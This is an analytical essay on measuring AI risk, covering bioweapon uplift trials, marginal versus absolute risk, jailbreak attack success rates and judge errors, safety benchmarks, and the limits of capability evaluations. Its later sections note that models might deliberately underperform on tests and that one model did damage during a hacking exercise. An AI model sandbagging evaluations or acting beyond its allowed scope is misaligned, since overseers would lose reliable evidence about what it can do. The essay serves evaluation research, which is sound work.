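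*A human doing the same job* is a natural baseline for a system that replaces or assists workers, but the choice of human matters. A model that only matched the technician in the table would be ten times as good as an unaided novice. For biological weapons, the relevant human has changed as models have improved. Mythos 5.1 is already past Anthropic's threshold for helping novices, so the company assesses whether models can replace or greatly speed up experts, as *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* explains. WDBO quotes an Anthropic report as saying that the company's 2025 models were well below the level needed to meaningfully assist a sophisticated user in dangerous biological research, but that the evidence is no longer certain for today's models.

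### People with and without a model

The most direct way to measure uplift is a trial with a control group that works without a model. Such trials were rare until recently. In July 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed such a trial for only one of seven companies, Anthropic, with groups of eight to ten people.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial from that summer. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked without human guidance on laboratory tasks that together resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The judges didn't know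 which group each sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of three tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), and Hong and colleagues found no significant difference. But they had planned the trial expecting 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the model group to succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The model group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, against 55.3%) and tended to get further through the steps of each task. The researchers pooled the tasks after the fact and estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

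*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers choose in advance the range of effects that would not be worrying, then test whether the data rule out anything outside it. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the 95% interval for the core sequence ran from 0.24 to 2.62 times the control group's success rate. If the researchers had set the upper limit at three times the control group's rate, they could have claimed that the effect was below it. They could not have claimed that the models less than doubled the success rate, and it would be a mistake to report the result as "the models gave no help".

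The result also went out of date quickly. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) describes a study in which the research organisations SecureBio and RAND examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. One task required participants to choose the right pieces of DNA before assembling them. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model group as having requested the right pieces, and only 12 finished the task, which suggested that poor manual skill was the main obstacle. But many had also requested wrong pieces and used them. Only 29 had both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so the success rate at the hands-on stage may have been as high as 41%, rather than 21%. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models had made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

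On tasks that need only a computer, models of about the same generation helped far more. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices had up to 13 hours for the longest problems, and those with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with models also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. This study was smaller, with 57 participants, ten of whom switched between the two conditions from task to task.

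So it makes little sense to talk about a single uplift from a model. Someone who has good laboratory skills but lacks knowledge may get an uplift closer to the computer result, while a beginner may get one closer to the laboratory result. Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often outscored the novices they were helping, which supports Vaccaro and colleagues' advice to test people alone, the AI alone, and the two together. If the AI alone does best, uplift may rise without any improvement in the model, because people learn to leave more of the work to it.

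Because human trials can take months, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest predicting the uplift of new models from their benchmark scores and running further trials as spot checks. But the contrast between the computer and laboratory results suggests that the predictions would have to be based on trials that resemble the threat, since a formula fitted to one setting could be badly wrong in the other.

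### From a ratio to a risk

Even a perfectly measured ratio isn't yet a risk. If a model doubles a 1% chance of success and ten people make an attempt each year, it adds 0.1 successes a year, or one per decade. If 1,000 people make an attempt, it adds ten a year. The general formula is

extra successes = number of attempts × original chance of success × (ratio − 1)

An uplift trial can estimate how many times more likely people are to succeed with an AI system's help, and perhaps their chance of success without it on a stand-in task. It can't estimate the number of attempts. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in risk in absolute terms because the harm from a given percentage increase depends on the original level of risk. A 5% rise in fatal heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in fatal shark attacks.

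Ratios are especially unhelpful when the baseline is close to zero. Vaccaro and colleagues define uplift as performance with AI divided by performance without it, so if nobody succeeds unaided and one person succeeds with a model, the uplift is infinite. They treat an infinite result as a sign that the model has made something newly possible and deserves the closest scrutiny. That seems a sensible precaution, but in a trial with 50 people in each group, a difference of one success could easily be luck, and zero unaided successes in 50 doesn't show that the true rate is zero.

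The formula also assumes that the number of attempts stays the same. If a model makes a weapon seem achievable, more people may try. If attempts rise from ten to 30 a year and the chance of success rises from 1% to 2%, expected successes rise sixfold, from 0.1 to 0.6 a year, although a trial would correctly show that the model doubles the chance of success. A model might also help people do more damage when they succeed, which a count of successes would not measure.

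Nobody has good figures for most of what is needed to estimate the risk of catastrophic misuse. For biological weapons, one would want to know how many people seriously try to make one each year, how many more would try if it were easier, where they usually fail, and how often the police stop them. People who try have strong reasons to hide it, and those who give up early may leave no trace. Successful attacks are so rare that one more or fewer would greatly change the estimated rate.

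Researchers try to get around this by splitting an attack into steps. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates each part of a scenario without AI, using historical frequencies, case studies and incident reports. After an expert in the field reviews the whole scenario, the paper estimates how AI would change each part. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a similar approach for scenarios such as ransomware attacks on small companies. It compares a world in which attackers get no significant benefit from AI with one in which they all make full use of it.

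This probably works better for ransomware than for biological weapons, because there are many more past attacks to learn from. Small errors can also build up across the steps. If a scenario has six steps and each estimate is twice as high as it should be, the final figure will be 64 times too high. The errors will usually partly offset one another, but not if they share a cause, such as experts who all overestimate how competent criminals are. The methodology paper notes that an AI system escaping human control has no real baseline, since that can't happen in a world without AI.

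A serious problem for the comparative view is that no one can tell whether a doubling of risk is disastrous or negligible without an absolute estimate of the risk that doubled. The view's supporters prefer comparisons because such estimates are so hard to make. If a new model is both less dangerous and more useful than the one it replaces, a company can switch without knowing how dangerous either of them is. But if the new model is more useful and somewhat more dangerous, which is common, the lack of an absolute estimate matters.

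### How small increases accumulate

Repeated comparisons can also let risk drift upwards. If a developer allows each release to be 20% riskier than the last, the risk could grow to about 2.5 times its original level after five releases and about 6 times after ten. Each release would still pass its own test, and every comparison may be accurate. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk for this reason. The Frontier Model Forum calls the problem "risk creep".

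The drift can also happen across companies, when each compares its new model with the riskiest one already available. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* notes that companies don't consistently specify whether their baselines include existing AI models. Without this, a reader can't tell whether "little additional risk" means little more than in 2023 or little more than last month.

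A developer's marginal risk can be small even when the total risk is very large. A reader's comment on *Marginal Risk is BS*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a toy example whose figures correspond to each developer having an 80% chance of building superintelligence, and a 90% chance of doom if anyone succeeds. With two developers the chance of doom is 86.4%, and with three it is 89.28%. Each of the three can therefore say that its own participation adds less than three percentage points. Those contributions add up to less than nine points, although the total is almost 90, because any one of the three developers would probably be enough to cause the disaster, so removing just one makes little difference.

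When each developer's risk is small, the risks roughly add up. Williams and colleagues give the example of two models that each carry a 1% chance of a loss-of-control event, for a combined chance of about 2%. The second model nearly doubles the danger, so a rival's recklessness is no excuse for adding to it.

The usual reply to the drift problem is to fix the baseline at a set date. If a developer measures every release against the world of 2023 and allows a total increase of 50%, the first two releases in the 20% example pass, at 1.2 and 1.44 times the original risk, and the third fails, at 1.73 times. The Frontier Model Forum reported in 2025 that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when assessing a model's risk before safeguards.

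Fixed baselines have drawbacks too. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a company might hold itself back while less careful rivals carry on, and that threats change over time for reasons unrelated to AI. Fixed baselines are also hard to reproduce. Experimenters can block chatbots, but they can't easily recreate the web of 2023 or find people who have learned nothing from AI since then. A sensible compromise would be to report two comparisons for every release, one with the fixed date to show how much has changed since then, and one with the best model already available to show what the release adds.

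A fixed baseline also makes a comparative rule work much like an absolute one. "No more than 1.5 times the risk in 2023" sets a ceiling on risk, even if nobody can express it in expected deaths. Whether it is a good ceiling depends on whether the risk in 2023 was tolerable.

### Driverless cars

Comparison works much better for driverless cars, because people have been counting human crashes for decades. Governments also estimate how many miles people drive, so researchers can convert the ratio between driverless and human crash rates into a number of crashes. Societies already license human drivers knowing that some will kill people. In the United States, roughly 40,000 people die on the roads each year. Someone who finds that figure appalling can still agree that replacing a human driver with a safer driverless car is an improvement.

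Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has compared its cars with human drivers and found that its cars had fewer crashes with injuries. Such a comparison is fair only if the human figures come from the same places and types of road, because a mile through busy junctions is more dangerous than a mile on a quiet suburban street.

Such a comparison, if fair, is good evidence that the cars were safer than human drivers on those roads during that period, as measured by injuries. Reporting differences complicate the figures because people often don't report minor crashes. Researchers can reduce this problem by counting only crashes that set off an airbag, which are harder to overlook.

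Settling whether the cars kill fewer people takes much more driving. American drivers are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet as deadly as the national average would drive 50 million miles without a death about half the time. The national average is also only a rough guide here, because it includes motorways and country roads.

Past mileage also can't rule out a fault that affects the whole fleet at once. Human drivers mostly make mistakes separately, but a bad software update could make thousands of cars repeat the same mistake on the same afternoon. The human baseline is also debatable, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. A passenger choosing between a Waymo and a sober, attentive taxi driver would need a different comparison.

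## The view that even rankings of models are often unsupported

Comparisons of AI models lack the agreed methods of counting that make crash rates comparable. They often use attack success rates, but evaluators disagree about what counts as a success and how many attempts the attacker gets. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) argues that many published conclusions about which model is safer, or which attack is stronger, don't follow from the numbers behind them. A model that looks safer in a flawed comparison may well be safer, but the comparison gives little reason to think so.

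### What an attack success rate estimates

Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after two years, and 40% of patients on the old drug are alive after three. These figures don't show that the new drug is better, and recruiting more patients wouldn't help, because the figures measure survival over different periods. Chouldechova and colleagues think AI researchers often make the mistake of comparing figures that measure different things.

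To avoid it, researchers have to specify the quantity they want to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues do this with a threat model that has three parts: a criterion *s* for what counts as a harmful reply, a distribution *D* of the harmful requests that matter, and a set of conditions *C*, such as what the attacker knows and can afford. If *L*(*P*) is the system's reply to request *P*, the quantity for a single try is

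α = probability that *s* counts *L*(*P*) as harmful, when *P* comes from *D* and the attacker works under *C*

An attack success rate is an estimate of α. To compute it, researchers replace *D* with a list of test requests and *s* with a judge, usually another AI model or a simple program that looks for certain phrases.

A comparison of two rates is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first, *conceptual coherence*, is that it makes sense to compare the underlying quantities. Comparing two-year survival with three-year survival fails this condition. The second, *measurement validity*, is that the rates accurately measure those quantities. Confidence intervals don't help establish either condition, because they account only for chance.

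### The number of tries

Despite its name, the "attack success rate" is often the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded, not the share of attacks that succeeded. Researchers can therefore raise it by making more attempts per request.

One of the failed comparisons comes from Huang and colleagues (2023), who tested two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, a model from Meta. Their attack, which varies the settings that control randomness in the model's replies, scored 89%. An older attack, which adds an optimised string of characters to the request, scored 31%. But the new attack's result for each request was chosen from 392 replies (eight under each of 49 settings), while the older attack produced only one reply. A request with a 1% chance of succeeding on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries.

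Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of repetition alone by sending harmful requests, with no jailbreak, to the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times each, at a setting that made its replies very random. At least one reply counted as harmful for 83% of the requests. In an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, the best of 17 jailbreaks scored 88% on that model, and many scored below 60%. The judges weren't identical, so the 83% and 88% aren't strictly comparable either, but much of the sophisticated attacks' success may come from having many tries.

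Those examples compare attacks, but the number of tries can also reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A has a 2% chance of giving a harmful reply to every request on a test. Model B has a 30% chance on one request in ten and no chance on the others, so its average is 3%. If tries are independent, the share of requests that get at least one harmful reply is as follows.

| Tries per request | Model A | Model B |
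|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 7.6% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 9.7% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 10.0% |

Model A is safer than Model B for up to three tries but far more dangerous after 100, so which model is safer depends on the threat. If most people ask once and give up, B will produce 50% more harmful replies than A. If a determined attacker wants the answer to one particular question, B will withhold the answers to nine questions in ten, while A will withhold hardly any. Even then, B would be the worse choice if the remaining tenth included the questions about nerve agents.

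An average over single tries isn't enough to predict how models will rank after many tries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) deals with this by giving each request its own unknown chance of success and using a beta distribution to describe how those chances vary. In practice, tries may also not be independent. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that near-duplicates, random variations and attacks that adapt to earlier refusals all produce different curves of success against number of tries, so the curve depends on the attack and the judge as well as the model.

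Longer conversations can make a similar difference. In Cisco's *proprietary problems*, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 have almost equal attack success rates when the attacker sends one message, at 2.19% and 2.74%. When the attacker can continue the conversation, the rates are 11.16% and 24.68%. The rate rose or fell by more than 15 percentage points for most of the 15 models, and three Amazon Nova models did better against the longer attacks.

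### Which requests, and which judge

A test may also contain requests that aren't harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were meant to break AI companies' usage policies, and reported attack success rates above 80% for political activities on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten political requests with OpenAI's policy. They found that complying would clearly break the policy for only one request, while seven were borderline and two were plainly fine. Several asked whether the model *could* do something, such as write campaign scripts, so a model could answer "yes" without writing any. A model that answers such questions will look more dangerous than one that refuses them.

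For the same reason, it is risky to conclude that a model is weaker on one subject than another, since one set of requests may be easier to refuse.

The judge causes subtler trouble. If it catches a share *TPR* (true positive rate) of harmful replies and wrongly flags a share *FPR* (false positive rate) of harmless ones, the expected result is

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two models each produce harmful replies 50% of the time and a judge correctly classifies 80% of each model's replies, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of the first model's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, but catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% for the second model. To compare the models, the judge therefore has to make the same kinds of errors in the same proportions for both, not just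 be equally accurate.

Judges do seem to err differently on different models. Researchers who attacked Claude 2.1 noticed that it had a way of replying safely that was rare in other models and that their judges often mistook for harm. In the same researchers' results for two later Claude models, changing the judge reversed the ranking, so at least one of the two rankings must be wrong. With a rule-based judge, the attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With an OpenAI model as the judge, it was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

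Small errors also build up over many tries. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it will flag at least one reply in a batch of 100 about 63% of the time. A perfectly safe model would then have a measured attack success rate of about 63%. This may partly explain a result in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), where a model answered each of 50 requests 100 times. The attack success rate was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge. Manual inspection put it at about 42%.

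Both crude judges and AI judges can be unreliable. In *PandaGuard* (2025), a judge that mainly looks for phrases of refusal gave consistently higher rates than AI judges, but the AI judges also differed in how strictly they judged identical replies. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) found that changes that didn't affect how harmful a reply was, such as changes of style, could raise the share of harmful replies a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. A model might therefore move up a ranking because its developer changed its tone. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) similarly argues that when a new attack gets a higher score, it is often unclear whether the attack is better at breaking models or at fooling judges.

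Researchers can fix this, at some expense, by checking a sample of each model's replies by hand. They can then estimate the judge's two error rates for that model and solve the formula for α. In the example above, (0.46 − 0.16) ÷ (0.76 − 0.16) and (0.60 − 0.30) ÷ (0.90 − 0.30) both give 0.5, so the false difference disappears. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting judge errors separately for each model, and say that researchers rarely do.

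### Whether a safety score measures safety

Even an accurate safety score may mostly measure how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the results of 26 chat models on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning. They reduced these results to one capability score per model, which captured about 71% of the variation, and then checked how closely the ranking by capability matched the ranking on each safety benchmark.

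On around half of the safety benchmarks, models' scores closely tracked their general capability. The correlation was 82.2% for ETHICS, which tests whether models recognise everyday moral norms, and 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether they repeat common misconceptions. For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. A developer could therefore improve its results on these safety benchmarks by training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such a gain as progress on safety.

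On other benchmarks, the correlation was negative, so more capable models tended to get lower safety scores. It was between −28% and −43% on three jailbreak tests, −66.8% for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and between −81% and −88% on a test of knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks, where knowing more lowers the safety score. The same large model could therefore rank near the top on one safety benchmark and near the bottom on another.

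A safety ranking can be correct even if it correlates highly with capability. If more capable models repeat fewer falsehoods, they are safer in that respect, whatever the cause. Ren and colleagues tested models ranging from tiny ones to some of the largest open models of 2024. Today's leading models are much closer in ability, so differences in safety training might account for more of the variation in their safety scores.

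Later work suggests that the problem persists. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) examined Petri, an automated auditing tool from Anthropic that scores conversations on 38 dimensions. About a third of the dimensions provided most of the information that distinguished one model from another, and these were a mixture of safety, capability and how active the model was. It would be hard to say what an average of all 38 scores measured.

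A low score on a dangerous task is also ambiguous, because the model may be unable to help or may have refused. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), by Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that developers should test every model both with and without safeguards. The paper found that companies rarely reported both sets of results at the time.

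They argue that the two results lead to different decisions. A model that lacks dangerous abilities and refuses dangerous requests is probably safe even if someone removes its safeguards. A model that lacks the abilities but complies may be safe to release, but its developer needs better safeguards before building a more capable one. A model that has the abilities but refuses may be safe to run on a company's own servers but not to offer as a download, since people can train the refusals out of it. A model that has the abilities and complies shouldn't be released in that state. A test run only with safeguards on can't distinguish the first model from the third. It also gives only a lower bound on the harm, because attackers may later find a jailbreak that the testers missed.

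In *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), Bowen and colleagues illustrated this with four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used harmless-looking chemistry questions to estimate each model's knowledge.

| Model | Correct answers on chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
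| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

The last three models look much alike in compliance, but o1's knowledge is similar to GPT-4o's, and a thief who stole o1 and removed its safeguards would gain more than one who stole Gemini. The order of the models depends on whether the concern is misuse by customers or theft, and a single safety ranking would hide this.

### Attempts at a fair ranking

Giving every model the same unseen requests, attacks, number of tries and judge would address some of these complaints, but Chouldechova and colleagues argue that it is neither sufficient nor always necessary for a valid comparison. A judge that errs differently on different models can still rank them in the wrong order. And tests for toxic speech in English and French need different requests, but can use the same definition of toxicity.

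Whether a ranking is supported also depends on the size of the difference. FAR.AI ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models under identical conditions and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates $58 for Grok 4.5. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the testers found no universal jailbreak and put the cost above $14,000. Only a very bad judge could create a gap of more than 200 times. But the test can't rank Claude Fable 5 against GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI says that neither result is a certificate of safety.

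The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, covers many more models. Gray Swan runs new releases on its own benchmarks and keeps the questions private so that they don't end up in training data. Its chemical weapons benchmark covers 54 models and reports the chance that an attack succeeds in one attempt. In November 2026, this was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 2.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon.

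The tracker does well on conceptual coherence because it states the number of attempts and uses the same benchmark for every model. Its measurement validity depends on the judge. False alarms could explain the whole gap between Astra and Gemini only if the judge wrongly flagged about four more of every 100 harmless replies from Gemini than from Astra, which is possible but would be quite a large error. A difference of one in 100 would be enough to explain the gap between Astra and Sol.

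A success rate for single attempts also doesn't establish how the models would rank after many attempts. If every request had the same 1.4% chance of succeeding against Astra and attempts were independent, 100 attempts at each would succeed on about 76% of requests. If the attack instead always worked on 1.4% of requests and never on the rest, the figure would still be 1.4% after 100 attempts. The same reasoning gives Gemini a range of 5.7% to almost 100%. The two ranges overlap so much that the tracker's ranking could reverse for an attacker who makes many attempts.

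The attacks come from public competitions. An attack that someone developed by breaking one model is likely to work on that model, so a benchmark made of such attacks may make the models used in the competitions look worse than equally vulnerable models that weren't. The competitions partly avoid this problem because people adapt their attacks to each model without knowing which model it is. In the competition that ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, and the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. But that rate depends on what people do after they succeed. Someone who reuses a working jailbreak 50 times will raise it much more than someone who moves on.

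Gautam and colleagues, most of them at the Norwegian research institute Simula, consider a Norwegian public agency that has to choose between two models when no safety benchmark exists for its language and laws. In their tool, SimpleAudit, one AI model (the auditor) plays a user who probes the model under test, and another (the judge) grades the conversation for severity. The agency has to fix the scenarios, auditor, judge and settings in advance. If it changes any of them, it can't compare the new scores with the old, because it is using a different instrument.

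First, they tested whether the instrument responds to safety at all by comparing normal models with copies whose tendency to refuse had been removed, which is close to a positive control. When one normal run and one altered run were picked at random, the normal run scored higher at least 89% of the time with any of the stronger auditors and judges. Second, they measured how much each factor affected the scores. The model under test mattered most (0.52 on a scale where 1 would mean that it explained everything the other factors didn't), but the auditor (0.28) and the judge (0.25) also mattered considerably. Third, they repeated the audits and found that ten runs gave scores stable to within about one point out of 100.

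Differences between judges largely cancelled out in comparisons of two models, but differences between auditors did not. A weak auditor misses problems, while a very strong one makes every model fail, which hides the differences between models. Simula's *Testing AI safety when no benchmarks exist* calls this a "Goldilocks problem". A vendor could choose an auditor that hides its model's weaknesses, so it matters that outsiders can repeat the audit with a different auditor.

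In the trial comparison, the Norwegian model Borealis scored 6 to 14 points higher than Google's Gemma 3 at three of four sizes and about the same at the smallest. But on scenarios about the Norwegian language, Borealis had more critical failures at three of the four sizes. The largest Borealis had the best average score, 43.7 out of 100, and failed critically in 15.3% of scenarios. An agency that read only the ranking might not realise that even the top model performed poorly.

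SimpleAudit meets the condition of conceptual coherence almost by design, and only partly meets that of measurement validity. Gautam and colleagues showed that the scores respond to the models' behaviour, but they checked the judges against a stronger AI model and left calibration against people for later. They also say the method can't show whether the scenarios capture what safety means for a Norwegian agency.

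### What would settle whether a ranking is real

Agreement between independent tests would be good evidence for a ranking. On Gray Swan's benchmarks for chemical misuse, biological misuse and cheating by agents, Astra does best, Sol second and Gemini 4 Neon worst. Three unrelated tests would put three models in the same order by chance only one time in 36, but Gray Swan made all three of these tests, and two of them test nearly the same thing. The evidence would be stronger if a second team, using its own requests, attacks and judge, got the same order for ten or 20 models, with samples large enough to rule out chance. If the order held for one try but not for 100, that would also be useful, because buyers would know which threats the ranking covers.

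A harder test is whether the ranking predicts harm in use, where people make requests that no benchmark contains. Counting incidents isn't enough, because popular models will have more of them, companies that search harder will find more, and attackers may drift towards the weakest model. A service that offers several models could avoid much of this bias by randomly assigning comparable requests to each model and having people grade a sample of the replies without knowing which model wrote them. If the models ranked as safer gave fewer harmful replies, the ranking would have passed an independent test. This would work for harms that happen often enough to count, such as bad medical advice or help with fraud, but not for help with a biological weapon.

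## The view that evaluations can reveal danger but not establish safety

Researchers can't count how often a model helps somebody make a biological weapon, so they test whether it could help at all. Success proves that the model has the ability, but a model that fails may have it too and may only have run out of time, needed a different tool or misread the instructions. Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute therefore conclude in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) that tests give a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound.

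Their main example is dated but still illustrates the point. On a 2024 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of buffer overflow vulnerabilities, a common kind of memory error. Another team then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a problem in steps. With it, the model exploited 71% of the vulnerabilities in one attempt and 100% in several. The 5% result was accurate but far below what the model could do.

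Even the lower bound applies only to tasks like those in the test. A program that had memorised the answers to an exam would score 100% and be useless on any other question. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a model that scores 60% on a set of cybersecurity questions will probably score about 60% on similar questions, but real attacks can involve tasks unlike those questions.

### Misuse, autonomous systems and future models

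Barnett and Thiergart are least pessimistic about evaluating existing models for misuse. Evaluators only have to get more out of a model than an attacker could, not find everything it could ever do. They can gain an advantage by testing a version that never refuses and training it further on dangerous tasks. That advantage disappears if the developer publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) or someone steals them. It may also be too small if the attacker is a government with its own experts. In 2024, Barnett and Thiergart thought this kind of assessment was possible in principle but that evaluators weren't yet doing it well enough.

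They don't think evaluations can robustly assess a model that acts on its own against people's wishes. Evaluators would have to measure close to the full extent of the model's abilities, since it might use some that no human knows how to draw out. Training it on examples of success doesn't solve this, because nobody can supply examples of an attack that humans haven't discovered. The model might also deliberately underperform. Tests of what a model chooses to do are limited in the same way as tests of ability. A staged opportunity to misbehave can reveal that a model is badly behaved, but passing the test doesn't show that the model is safe.

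To anticipate dangerous abilities in future models, developers look for precursors, milder abilities that they expect to appear first. Some precursors are fairly reliable, since a model will almost certainly learn basic programming before it can hide malicious code in a complicated program. But a change in training could produce a precursor and a dangerous ability at the same time, or so close together that no test is run between them. A developer worried about misuse could still test the finished model before releasing it. That might be too late for an autonomous model, which could do damage during training, internal use or the test itself, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's hacking exercise.

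Barnett and Thiergart argue in *Declare and Justify* (2024) that regulators should make developers publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, have outside experts review the justifications, and halt development if the justifications are inadequate. A developer who argues from test results that an existing model is safe assumes that the test tasks are suitable, that elicitation is good enough, and that the evaluators considered every relevant route to harm. The first two assumptions are familiar from the hospital safety case. Forecasts about future models need versions of all three, plus four more assumptions. Precursor abilities must be necessary for the dangerous ones, the gap between them must be wide enough, the evaluators must track everything that makes models better, and their forecasts must be accurate.

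Applied strictly, the proposal would stop much AI development, because Barnett and Thiergart see no current way to justify the assumption of full elicitation for autonomous systems. Someone who thinks that goes too far could still accept the first half of the proposal, which is that developers publish a list of their assumptions. Publishing the list takes little effort and lets critics see exactly which assumption to challenge.

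### How much elicitation changes a score

In a hacking test, evaluators begin elicitation by giving the model clear instructions, the right tools and a scaffold. They may then train it on examples of successful attacks, allow it several attempts, or let it work for longer. They measure the length of a run in tokens, the pieces of words that a model reads and writes. A long run can exceed the amount of text the model can process at once, so many scaffolds now use compaction, in which the model replaces its earlier work with a summary and continues.

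Evaluators also have to decide how to score refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that the model refused every question in one biology test. On another, it scored 77%, just below the experts' 80%, but it would have beaten them if refusals had counted as correct answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) explains that the company counts refusals as correct when it decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, which is the right policy because it is better to overestimate a dangerous capability than to underestimate it.

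In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) illustrate how small losses in testing can compound. If a test falls short in nine ways, and each preserves 90% of the model's performance, only 39% remains, though they note that in practice the losses interact and one good choice can make up for a bad one. They argue that a claim about a model's ability is a claim about a test configuration unless it states how the ability was elicited. Yet among the academic papers on reasoning models that they could read in full, only 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

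The best recent evidence comes from giving models longer runs. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, reports that models solved about 8% of its hacking tasks only when the limit per run rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, which few attackers would find too expensive.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) later estimated the length of the longest hacking tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This length rises from roughly two hours to 14 when the models can use up to 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million. The 14-hour figure is partly an extrapolation, because the longest task in AISI's suite took 12 hours. But even a much smaller increase would matter to anyone who had relied on the two-hour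 figure.

Longer runs don't help everywhere. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models far more tokens than usual on five benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
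| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure rests on only 12 problems, and the gains varied widely between models. McFadyen and colleagues also gave a model credit if any of its submissions was right, so part of the improvement comes from extra guesses. Extra guesses help only someone who can recognise the right answer. A hacker usually can, because they can see whether a break-in worked. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submissions added 25.2 points when models learned whether each answer was correct, and 9.3 when they didn't.

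On AISI's hacking tasks, all ten models that McFadyen and colleagues examined were still improving at 50 million tokens. Newer models also tend to reach higher scores when given more tokens, so a test with a fixed token limit may underestimate them more than it did older models.

Two teams can disagree about whether a model is an improvement. OpenAI found that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did better than all its earlier models in simulated network attacks. The security company Irregular found it similar to GPT-5 or slightly weaker, and reported that it solved none of six hard challenges. The teams used different tasks, and Irregular hadn't had time to experiment much with compaction, the model's main new feature. Irregular still cited the failure on hard challenges as a reason to think the model couldn't automate serious attacks.

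### Scores without an argument

Outsiders rarely know enough about how a company elicited a model's capabilities to judge the quality of that work. They can still check whether the company explains why its results indicate safety. In 2025, critics complained that companies' evaluation reports mostly didn't support the claims in them.

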